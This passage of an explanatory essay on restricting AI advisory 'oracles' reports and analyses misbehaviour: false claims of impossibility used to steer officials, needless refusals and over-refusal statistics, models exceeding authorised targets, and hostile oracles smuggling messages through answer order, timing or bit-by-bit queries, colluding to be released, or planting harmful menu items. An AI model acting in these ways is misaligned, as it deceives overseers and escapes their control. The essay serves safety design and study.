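If one plan in 10,000 fools the Predictor, a list of eight plans has less than one chance in a thousand of containing such a plan. A short list also lets the authority's engineers examine every plan. If they could accept the results of any of the eight, nobody needs to predict which one the solver will pick. This second safety argument, called bounding, does not depend on the solver's motives.

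### An oracle with a menu

The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke has to choose its answer from a list L that people write. In the most extreme version, it can answer only "yes" or "no". As with their counterfactual oracle, the worry is that the system could give an answer that persuades people to release it. The list protects people from this as long as it contains no such answer.

The reward also has to be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for its reward on the current question and is indifferent to everything after the episode ends. If it optimized for total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

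In their stock-market example, L is a list of companies and the oracle names the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the one it named. With five companies, naming the best earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

People always read this oracle's answer, so it can make its own forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them, or questions that are "top answer preserving". If ∅ is a blank answer, this means that

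argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

with both sides taken over the answers o′ in L. In words, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent is also the one that scores best when it speaks.

Suppose the water authority asks which of two districts will see the larger fall in lead next year, and rewards the oracle according to the size of the fall in the district it names. If the oracle gave no answer, lead would fall by 3 micrograms per litre in the north and 2 in the south. But the authority sends extra crews to whichever district the oracle names, which would raise the fall to 4 if it names the north or 5 if it names the south. The oracle therefore gets the larger reward by naming the south. The authority wanted a forecast, but the oracle has decided where the crews go. Limiting the oracle to these two answers limits the damage, since either district was an acceptable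 place to send the crews.

Some questions have no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. If people fund the research project that the oracle recommends, they cannot tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list and rewarding the oracle according to how much better people judge its choice to be. The judgement can be entirely subjective, so people can ask for things they would recognise as good but cannot define.

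Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, drew several more proposals. In one entry, the oracle would choose a location in a piece of software and a type of bug, and experts would then look for that bug there. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. One used the oracle to predict where investigators would find evidence of serious crimes, and the other used it to criticise plans.

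The plan critic would suit the water authority. Its staff list possible weaknesses in their lead programme, such as the river, the leaky mains or householders who refuse entry. The oracle picks one and the staff pick another at random. They spend a week thinking about both and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. A hostile oracle could direct them away from the real flaw, but it could not write an essay persuading them that the flaw does not matter.

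### Closing the door before the answer takes effect

In the stock-market example, the episode lasts a week, so the reward can depend on what people do with the answer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a system whose episodes end before its answers can affect the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In an episode of m steps, it tries to maximise the expected value of

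r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

and nothing else. The safety argument is short:

1. BoMAI chooses its texts only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the world outside until the operator opens the door.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and by then the operator has given all the rewards.
4. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase its reward.

The formal result holds only in the limit, after the system has learned from many episodes, and only under a further assumption about how the system models the world. The algorithm also can't be run in practice, because it has to simulate the entire world and many alternative versions of it.

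BoMAI doesn't need a fixed list of allowed answers, because its design tries to remove the incentive to send a harmful text rather than block the text itself. But BoMAI still has an incentive to please the operator, who has to grade a five-year plan before the door opens and so can only judge how good it looks. BoMAI might therefore win a high grade with a bad plan, which the operator would then take out of the room.

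### Counting bits

A menu of m equally available answers carries log₂ m bits, where one bit is a choice between two alternatives. Eight answers carry 3 bits. Ten questions with eight answers each carry 30 bits, because there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences of answers. The authority's engineers can study eight answers in detail, but not a billion sequences.

A free-form plan of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 has 1,000⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, so it can carry up to 500 × log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 5,000. The actual figure is lower because most of those versions are gibberish.

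Some proposals that sound narrow allow a large number of possible answers. The crime-prediction entry lets the oracle name any coordinates on Earth. If it can specify a ten-metre square of land, its answer carries about 40 bits, more than the answers to the ten menu questions combined. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers a probability given to three figures, which has roughly 1,000 possible values, or 10 bits. Conveying as much through answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would take more than six of them. The longer answer may still be worthwhile if it saves enough follow-up questions.

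The timing of an answer can also carry information. If the solver can choose when to reply within an hour and the operators can see the exact second, the timing adds nearly 12 bits to a menu meant to allow only 3 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes those extra bits.

A menu limits the solver's influence only if the solver has no other way to affect the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a way to discourage an AI from using other routes. Designers compare a world where the AI wrote a message with one where the AI was never switched on and a random generator happened to produce the same message. They penalise the AI for any remaining difference between the two worlds. This leaves the message as the only route, but the message can still be very dangerous, so the method would work best alongside a limit on what the message may contain. Unlike a menu,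 the method requires designers to instil the right penalty in the AI.

Bits measure how much choice the solver has, but even a one-bit answer can do great harm. If the authority asks "Is the water safe to drink?", a false "yes" could poison a city. The authority should ask a menu oracle only those questions where the authority could survive acting on the worst answer.

### One bad answer is enough for a hostile solver

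Suppose the engineers review every item carefully, but each one they approve still has a probability p = 0.001 of being seriously harmful in a way they missed. A solver that pays no attention to hidden harm will pick a harmful item one time in a thousand, however long the menu is. A hostile solver that can recognise the harmful items needs only one to be there. If the flaws are independent, the probability of that is

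1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

For 8 items this is about 0.8 per cent, and for 1,000 items it is about 63 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same engineers usually write all the items, and one false belief about phosphate could spoil every plan that uses it. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one harmful item lower than the formula gives. If the items are either all harmful or all harmless, the chance is 0.1 per cent for a menu of any length, but when they are all harmful, an honest solver does as much harm as a hostile one. The chance is higher than the formula gives if flaws coincide less often than they would by chance. However the flaws are related, it can never exceed m × p, which is 0.8 per cent for 8 items and 100 per cent for 1,000.

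The value of p is harder to defend than the formula. Past reviews can show how often the engineers missed harms that somebody later noticed, but a superintelligence might know of harms that nobody has noticed yet. The value also applies only to items that people wrote in good faith. If the solver, or another AI that shares its aims, helps to draft the menu, it can plant a harmful item, and the calculation no longer applies.

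### Many small answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how individually safe answers can be unsafe when combined. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe items, but together they can produce any of 1,024 combinations, one of which could be a dangerous message. If that message would get both oracles released, they have a reason to cooperate in producing it.

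The arrangement is safe if people can verify the first half, reward the oracle that produced it and shut that oracle down before they start the other oracle. Few planning questions can be split this way. For example, the authority cannot verify the first thirty steps of a lead programme without knowing the other thirty.

Resetting the solver after each answer clears its memory, but every version could still arrive at the same scheme independently, especially if the data mention earlier answers. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) examined an AI that can answer only "yes" or "no" and is reset after each answer. He concluded that it might in principle smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice. Much depends on whether it can hide its dishonesty, because a solver that uses its answers to spell out a message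 will sometimes have to give the wrong answer, and people who check some of the answers may catch it.

The owners can also undo the restriction themselves. An impatient official could ask "Is the first bit of the best plan a 1?", then ask about the second bit, and have a 500-word plan after about 5,000 questions. The owners therefore need to limit the total number of bits as well as the size of each answer.

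Even a choice from a harmless-looking list can affect what happens much later. In one entry in the *Contest*, the oracle chooses the best action from a list written by people, who later reward it according to the results. A commenter imagined that a hostile AI was about to appear elsewhere and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle might choose a different action, because the hostile AI, once in control, could give it the maximum reward. For this to happen, the oracle would have to foresee a great deal, and the episode would have to last long enough for the takeover to come before the reward. Shorter episodes make this less likely, but they also give people less time to find out whether the advice was good.

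### Templates and permitted actions

The authority could require the solver to fill in a form, which allows more answers than a menu but fewer than free text. Each step of a plan might consist of one of 12 permitted actions, one of 40 districts and one of 60 months. That gives 28,800 possibilities per step, so each step carries up to about 14.8 bits and a plan of 60 steps carries up to 889 bits.

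The form removes persuasive prose, including the vague paragraph about road closures, but the oracle could still hide a message elsewhere, for example in the order of the steps. The order makes no difference to the crews, because each step lists its month, but the order of sixty different steps can carry 272 bits. Sorting the steps automatically by month, district and action removes this freedom. A similar problem came up in the *Contest* discussion about mathematical proofs. A valid proof can contain a hidden message in its unnecessary steps, and one suggested remedy was to demand the shortest proof, so that the oracle has less to choose.

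After sorting, about 617 bits remain, and nobody can review 2⁶¹⁷ plans in advance. The authority can still prove certain facts about all of them. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for agent frameworks, the ordinary software that receives an AI's requests and carries them out. They treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action of a fixed type, for any reason. The proof has to show that the framework obeys a policy whatever the AI returns. They write the policy as a condition

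Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s is the state before the step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the effect that the framework lets through and s′ is the state afterwards. If the policy forbids an action, the framework produces no effect. Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that every step of the detailed model of the software matches a permitted step of the simplified one. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for language-model agents, and a proof-checking program called Dafny verified the result.

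The authority could use such a proof for the program that prints the solver's plans. If s records the money committed so far, the program can reject any step that would take the total above 250 million dollars. The guarantee then covers combinations of steps as well as single ones. However, it covers only harms that somebody has thought to track, so it may again miss harm to the river.

The method assumes "effect exclusivity", which means that every outside effect passes through the interface that the proof covers. Bugs in the operating system or hardware can break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend ordinary isolation as well. An advisory solver also has a reader, and although the proof can guarantee that no printed step exceeds the budget, it cannot cover what the operations manager comes to believe after reading sixty steps. Similarly, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness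 and deception from their method's scope because no rule about permitted actions can express them.

A limit on length needs less preparation. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only messages shorter than K. A tight limit would exclude blueprints for unfamiliar machinery and long attempts at persuasion. But nobody knows K, which presumably depends on who reads the message and what they asked. The limit can also cut out the explanation an engineer would need to judge a plan.

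Designers can restrict an oracle's subject as well as the format of its answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) favours studying oracles for a single field, and treats computer algebra programs, which solve equations and calculate integrals, as primitive examples. An oracle that returns only the pressure in a pipe has little opportunity to influence anybody. But Sarma and Hay warn that a flaw that is harmless in a specialised oracle could become dangerous inside a larger system, because a more general AI might exploit it to mislead people.

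### Asking several isolated copies

The authority could run several solvers that cannot communicate and release an answer only if they all agree. If at least one solver is honest, the authority will release a false answer only if that solver makes the same mistake. The other solvers can block an answer by disagreeing, but they cannot replace it with their own.

Comparing answers from exact copies of a solver is useless, because copies given the same inputs will always agree, whether or not they are honest. The solvers therefore have to differ. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that if their motives also differ, and none knows the others' motives, they are unlikely to settle on the same lie. Hiding these motives from the solvers is one of the few cases in which the paper expects restricting an oracle's input to help.

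In the *Contest* discussion, a commenter proposed choosing the number of oracles at random, training them from different starting points and having a program delete all the results unless they matched. Another replied that dishonest oracles might also agree, since there may be only one most advantageous lie. The objection is fair, and especially serious if the oracles were all trained similarly, because they may then have learned similar goals.

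Agreement is also easier to use for some questions than for others. Two honest solvers should agree on which of eight programmes costs least, but they would almost never write the same sixty-step plan, because many good plans exist. A rule requiring identical plans would therefore reject nearly all of them. The authority could have each solver score the others' plans, but the solvers would then receive each other's text and no longer be isolated.

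### The price of a short menu

Restricting the oracle to a menu of answers limits how much it can help as well as how much harm it can do. A menu with one item is the safest, but it conveys no information and so gives no advice. A menu that people write by hand contains only what they have already thought of. Suppose the engineers would have chosen a programme that costs 180 million dollars, and the cheapest adequate one on their list costs 150 million. Even a perfect oracle can save them only 30 million, because it cannot tell them about a 90 million dollar programme that nobody listed.

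This is still valuable when candidates are easy to write but hard to compare. A pharmaceutical company with a thousand plausible compounds might gain a great deal from learning which one to test first. The water authority may benefit in the same way if its engineers already know every sensible way to deal with lead and disagree only about the order of work.

A template relaxes the limit because it permits combinations that nobody has considered individually. The solver might schedule phosphate and pipe replacement in a sequence that no engineer would have tried. It still could not propose a new pipe lining, since "apply new lining" is not among the 12 actions. A free-form list of steps could describe the lining, how to make it and how to install it without digging up the street, but the authority would have to accept up to 5,000 bits that nobody reviewed in advance.

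## Refusals: no plan exists, no plan is allowed, or no plan is safe to publish

However tightly the authority restricts the solver's answers, it has to allow "no plan". A mistaken or dishonest refusal can do harm, even though a refusal looks like the safest output because it gives crews nothing to carry out. The authority will still react to it, perhaps by raising the budget, dropping a rule or giving up on the lead.

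The symbol ⊥ covers three situations, which call for different evidence and leave the authority with different options:

| Reason for refusing | What the solver is claiming | Evidence it can give | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No plan meets every rule | A proof that others can check | Relax a rule |
| Forbidden | A policy bars the answer, whether or not a plan exists | The policy, and who can waive it | Ask for a waiver or a narrower answer |
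| Uncertain or unsafe | No plan it found is likely enough to work, or safe enough to release | Probabilities and a track record | Supply more data or accept more risk |

When the solver refuses, it should report which of the three reasons applies. If the authority mistook a forbidden request for an impossible one, it might find another 150 million dollars and get the same refusal.

### Proving that no plan exists

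Suppose the rules require crews to replace all 40,000 of the city's lead pipes, and the data list a price of 10,000 dollars each. The work would cost 400 million dollars, but the budget is 250 million. The solver can attach this calculation to its refusal as a certificate of impossibility, the counterpart of a certificate that a plan works. Anyone can check it without trusting the solver. It proves only that the task is impossible given the inputs. If the true price is 6,000 dollars, the work is affordable and the authority has to correct its data.

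Some conflicts are harder to spot but have certificates that are nearly as simple. Suppose crews may line a pipe for 4,000 dollars instead of replacing it, but the health regulator allows at most 20,000 linings. If x is the number of pipes replaced and z the number lined, the rules are

x + z ≥ 40,000

10,000x + 4,000z ≤ 250,000,000

z ≤ 20,000

The certificate is a list of three multipliers: 10,000, 1 and 6,000. To check it, an engineer rewrites the first rule as −x − z ≤ −40,000, multiplies each rule by its number and adds the results. Both unknowns cancel, which leaves

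0 ≤ −400,000,000 + 250,000,000 + 120,000,000 = −30,000,000

This is false, so no combination of replacing and lining can satisfy all three rules. The engineer doesn't need to know how the solver found the multipliers.

Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints conflict. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknown quantities and b the limits. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

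- Some x satisfies Ax ≤ b.
- Some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0.

The entries of y are the multipliers. The condition Aᵀy = 0 means the unknowns cancel, and bᵀy < 0 means the limits add up to a negative number. For linear problems, a claim of impossibility therefore has a certificate exactly when it is true.

The multipliers also help the authority decide what to change. The rules conflict by $30 million. The authority could add that much to the budget, persuade the regulator to allow 5,000 more linings (5,000 × $6,000), or leave 3,000 pipes untouched (3,000 × $10,000). Any one of these changes would be just enough.

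Many rules are not linear. A road schedule has rules such as "close Mill Street or Bridge Street in March, but not both". Computer programs can search for a way to satisfy all such rules at once, and when there is none, they can record a proof in small steps. For example, one step derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The proof ends when the steps reach a contradiction, and a separate, much simpler program can check every step. The authority still has to make sure that the statements given to the program match its rules. If somebody translates a four-hour limit on each outage as four hours in total, a valid proof may not show that the actual rules are impossible to satisfy.

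### Why a false "impossible" can go unnoticed

One example is enough to show that a plan exists, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every possible plan, which can make it too long to use. Suppose a scheduler has to fit 51 jobs into 50 slots, one job to a slot. Counting shows that this is impossible. But if a proof may use only steps like the one above, its minimum length grows exponentially with the number of jobs. Adding steps that can count makes the proof short, but nobody knows whether any set of checkable steps gives every unsolvable formula a short proof.

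Most real problems can't be stated as a formula, because nobody can list every way a treatment might make people ill or every pipe lining chemists might invent. For these problems, the most the solver can honestly report is that it searched and found no plan. If the solver searches well, that is good evidence that no plan exists, but it is not proof.

Somebody may notice a bad plan when it fails, but if the solver wrongly reports that no plan exists, people may stop looking for one, and then nothing will reveal the mistake. A solver whose goal was to get the authority to use phosphate could report that the task is impossible until the authority dropped its rule about the river, and the officials would believe that they had made a hard choice themselves.

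Ordinary reasoning errors can have the same effect. In *Skeptic* (2026), an AI coordinator managed a robot's attempts to learn tasks such as opening a drawer. It gave up on some tasks, claiming that a necessary step was impossible, but later runs refuted such claims for eleven tasks. In several cases, the coordinator had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement, such as a movement of 1.9 centimetres. Two other claims went unrefuted only because no run solved the tasks.

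The authority should therefore treat a claim of impossibility without a certificate as a report that the search failed. It could also test the solver on problems its own engineers have already solved, leaving their plans out of the data. This would catch honest mistakes, though a deceptive solver might recognise the tests.

### Answering when no answer exists

Current models often make the opposite mistake and answer impossible requests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents recognised an unsolvable planning task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). Many of these successes came from one task in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, agents wrongly claimed only once that no plan existed. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old.

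Newer models do better on engineering problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one impossible in each pair, without warning them that a problem might be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. A reply could point out the flaw and still carry the status "solved". Yang and Wang later asked four models from one provider to name and explain any defect. Three rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

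Whether a model recognises an impossible problem can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), three models accepted designs for beams 10 to 30 per cent beyond the point of collapse, although they had calculated the limit precisely in separate questions. When asked only whether a design was feasible, two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected every impossible new design and no feasible ones. They even rejected designs that they had accepted when asked for a full answer. The water authority could therefore run its solver twice, first asking only whether any plan can meet the rules and then asking for the plan. If the two answers disagree, somebody should investigate before crews start digging.

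The solver also needs an explicit option to refuse. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models became far worse at detecting that a problem had no solution when they were not given the option of returning an empty answer. Even with that option, the models' claims that no solution existed seemed to depend more on how difficult the problem looked than on whether it had a solution. This is another reason to ask for a certificate.

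*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a sound version, which the agent should carry out, and a version with a single flaw that should make it refuse or ask a question. When the flaw was a conflict between constraints, agents handled 90 per cent of the sound versions correctly but only 41 per cent of the flawed ones. Across all flaws, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. A more capable solver will therefore not necessarily be better at refusing.

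Training can help a model recognise impossible problems if it includes problems known to be impossible. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) used different rewards and penalties for recognising an unsolvable problem, wrongly calling a problem unsolvable, and declining one that was beyond the model's current ability. With puzzles and mathematics problems, this raised a small model's detection of unsolvable problems from 38.8 to 87.5 per cent, and its accuracy on solvable ones from 43.4 to 69.4 per cent. When training penalised false refusals but contained no unsolvable problems, models stopped refusing. Such a training set would be much harder to assemble for city water programmes, because people rarely know for certain that no plan exists.

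A system that keeps trying to complete an impossible task may also ignore its limits. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. An advisory solver cannot act outside its target, but it can write a plan that breaks a rule without disclosing it.

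### When an answer would also help an attacker

Some requests have answers that the solver should not give to everyone. Suppose the authority wants to protect its pumps and asks how a saboteur might disable them. A saboteur could pose as the authority and ask the same question. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case in which Claude Opus 5.5 declined to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but described such tactics to a user who claimed to expect them from a coworker.

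A clever enough AI might word its advice so that it helped only the defender. Mattsson and colleagues studied this possibility with a game in which a defender chooses a row of a table and an attacker chooses a column. The entry where they meet is the defender's gain and the attacker's loss. Either player may choose at random, with probabilities of their choosing. The defender's best strategy, called maximin, maximizes her worst expected result, and the attacker's minimax strategy minimizes her best expected result. Both players know the table, but it may be too large for them to work out these strategies without the AI.

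They proved that no AI can meet all of these conditions:

1. Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender compute her maximin strategy.
2. Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker compute his minimax strategy.
3. No situational awareness: both players receive the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof shows how the attacker can turn the defender's strategy into his own:

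1. If the advice is maximally helpful, the defender can compute her strategy from it.
2. The attacker has the same advice and at least as much computing ability, so he can compute her strategy too.
3. He finds the columns that do best against it. His own best strategy uses only these columns.
4. He then chooses their probabilities so that every row the defender uses gives her the same expected result. This is a set of linear equations with one solution, which he can calculate.

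Suppose a guard can protect only one of two pumping stations. An attack on an unguarded station costs 3 million dollars at the north station and 1 million at the south, and an attack on a guarded station costs nothing. The guard should protect the north station three-quarters of the time, because the expected loss is then 0.75 million whichever station is attacked. The attacker wants to attack the north station with a probability q that makes the expected loss the same whichever station the guard protects. Solving 1 − q = 3q gives q = 1/4. Anyone can solve a game this small without help, but the same method works for much larger ones once the attacker knows the defender's strategy.

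"Harmfulness" here means only that the attacker can find his best strategy. The theorem does not show that public advice leaves the defender worse off than no advice. In the example, a guard who follows the advice has an expected loss of 0.75 million even if the saboteur knows the advice. In larger games, the defender can lose the benefit of mistakes that the attacker would have made without help.

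Several assumptions limit the result. The players meet once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Mattsson and colleagues chose such games because they give "helpful" and "harmful" precise meanings, not because most real conflicts work this way. The games are also "generic", which rules out certain coincidental ties. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as problems like the linear equations in the last step. The result is interesting only if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, because otherwise the attacker can find his best strategy without advice.

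If the conjecture is true and the attacker does need help, any two of the conditions can hold together. An AI can give full advice to the defender privately, give it to everyone, or say nothing. Private advice seems natural here because the water authority is a known customer, but a plan that hundreds of crew members have to read may not stay private. Anthropic already gives different users different access. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to Mythos, the more permissive version. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest asking questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker, but they warn that an attacker might invent experiences or behave well for a while to get advice later.

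### Sharing part of the answer, and what silence reveals

Mattsson and colleagues use a treasure hunt to show how a defender loses her advantage when an AI's advice is shared with the attacker. The treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and the attacker finds it half the time, so she expects 3/4. If the AI tells both, they always split the treasure and she gets 1/2.

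In other games, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by publishing only part of what it knows. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. In A and B, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in C and D, only the attacker's does. If the AI always publishes the exact situation, the defender gets 1 in A and B but 0 in C and D, for an average of 1/2. If it identifies A and B but gives the same message in C and D, the defender still gets 1 in A and B. In C and D, the attacker has to guess, so the defender expects 1/2, which raises her average to 3/4. The attacker does no better than if the AI had said nothing.

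A partial refusal could work the same way for the water authority. The solver might publish instructions for installing an alarm on every pump but withhold the list of pumps that lack one. Finding the best partial disclosure can be computationally very hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

Silence can also give information away. In another of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI trying to help the defender publishes proof of strength whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then knows that silence means weakness and makes a major attack on weak defenders, who get −10. The defender's average falls to −3.5. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case,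 the defender would get 2 again.

If a solver refuses to discuss a pump only when it has found a weakness there, its refusal reveals that the weakness exists. The people who run the solver should decide which questions are off limits before it works out the answers, and have it refuse all of them in the same way. The solver can still name the policy and the person who can waive it, because neither depends on what it found.

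A hidden refusal is worse for honest users than an open one. In June 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the documentation for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, about measures that would make it less effective on requests to develop advanced language models without users being able to tell. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and soon reversed the policy. Its developer team announced, in a notice that thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that flagged requests would visibly go to a different model and that software customers would receive a reason for the refusal. If the advisory solver secretly weakened a plan, crews might carry it out, whereas an open refusal would at least prompt the authority to look elsewhere.

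### How sure the solver has to be

The solver may also find a permitted plan but be unsure whether it will work. Suppose that releasing a plan that works is worth 1, releasing one that fails costs c, and refusing is worth 0. If the plan has a probability w of working, the solver should release it when

w − c(1 − w) > 0, which means w > c / (1 + c)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. Refusing also does harm, because people keep drinking the lead. If c is the harm from a failure and d is the harm from refusing, both as multiples of the good from a success, the threshold is (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 9 and d = 2, it falls to 0.7. The authority should set c and d, because they depend on how much it values the possible results. The guardrail in Scientist AI uses another kind of threshold, which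 limits how much releasing an answer may raise the estimated risk of harm.

Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 on factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting abstentions as zero, which is equivalent to setting c = 1 and d = 0. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would have put Mythos 5.1 further behind.

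A single refusal based on uncertainty is hard to check. If the solver withholds a plan because it gives the plan only a 60 per cent chance of working, neither success nor failure would prove that estimate wrong. A long record is more useful, since about 60 in every 100 such plans should work if the estimates are accurate. But nobody carries out the plans that the solver withholds, so the authority would have to test the solver on old projects, with the results left out of the data.

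Raising the threshold prevents more bad plans but also withholds more good ones. Something similar happens when a model judges whether a request is harmful. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless test requests but gave harmful help in response to 5.33 per cent of the harmful ones. With the instructions used in the company's chat service, it refused 0.34 per cent of the harmless requests and gave harmful help in response to 0.47 per cent of the harmful ones. At these rates, among 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, the instructions would prevent about five harmful responses and cause about three needless refusals. With 100,000 harmless requests and the same 100 harmful ones, they would cause about 340 needless refusals to prevent the same five harmful responses.

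These figures don't count refusals by the separate safeguards around the model, which can block many more requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. By September, Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards for Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests.

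Refusing harmless requests does not always make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with downloadable weights, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful responses (r = −0.032). On one set of tests, Airavata-7B refused 40.70 per cent of harmless requests but still gave unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80 and 0.16 per cent. Changing a model's refusal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer errors of both kinds.

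More context can also reduce needless refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests and found that Gemini-2.5 refused an average of 66.2 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Every model tested refused fewer harmless requests when it also received a written description of the background. The water authority could likewise explain why it is asking about weak points in its pumps, but a saboteur could write the same explanation.

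## Checking a plan that nobody could have predicted

When the solver returns a plan instead of a refusal, the gatekeeper has to judge something that nobody on the staff could have written. Judging it may still be much easier than writing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication.

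The gap in difficulty between finding a plan and checking one usually grows with the size of the problem. A plan made of sixty yes-or-no choices has more than 10¹⁸ possible versions, but comparing one version with a list of written rules takes a single pass through the list. The gap is often enormous in practice, but nobody has proved that any problem of this kind is fundamentally harder to solve than to check. This open question is known as P versus NP.

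### A small program that accepts or rejects

Mathematicians exploit this gap most fully with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel, the small trusted program that every proof has to pass. The kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A bad step should fail even if the proof's writer is careless, dishonest or far cleverer than any mathematician.

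On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, so people had to find the error by reading. Lean's kernel would almost certainly have rejected the faulty step.

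A month later, an AI-written proof in Lean appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. People rushed to run the proof through a checker that Breitner had just finished. They could establish that it was correct without being able to produce it themselves or predict its steps.

Checking can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, and the Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to process it. Anthropic had to lend the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger also ran the code in isolation at first, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

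In 2017, Sarma and Hay recommended connecting computer algebra programs to theorem provers so that a calculated answer could come with a proof. Formal proofs were rare then because writing them was often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics. AI has since made them much easier to write, for software as well as mathematics. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

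The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Ordinary testing could never try every possible input of that size.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

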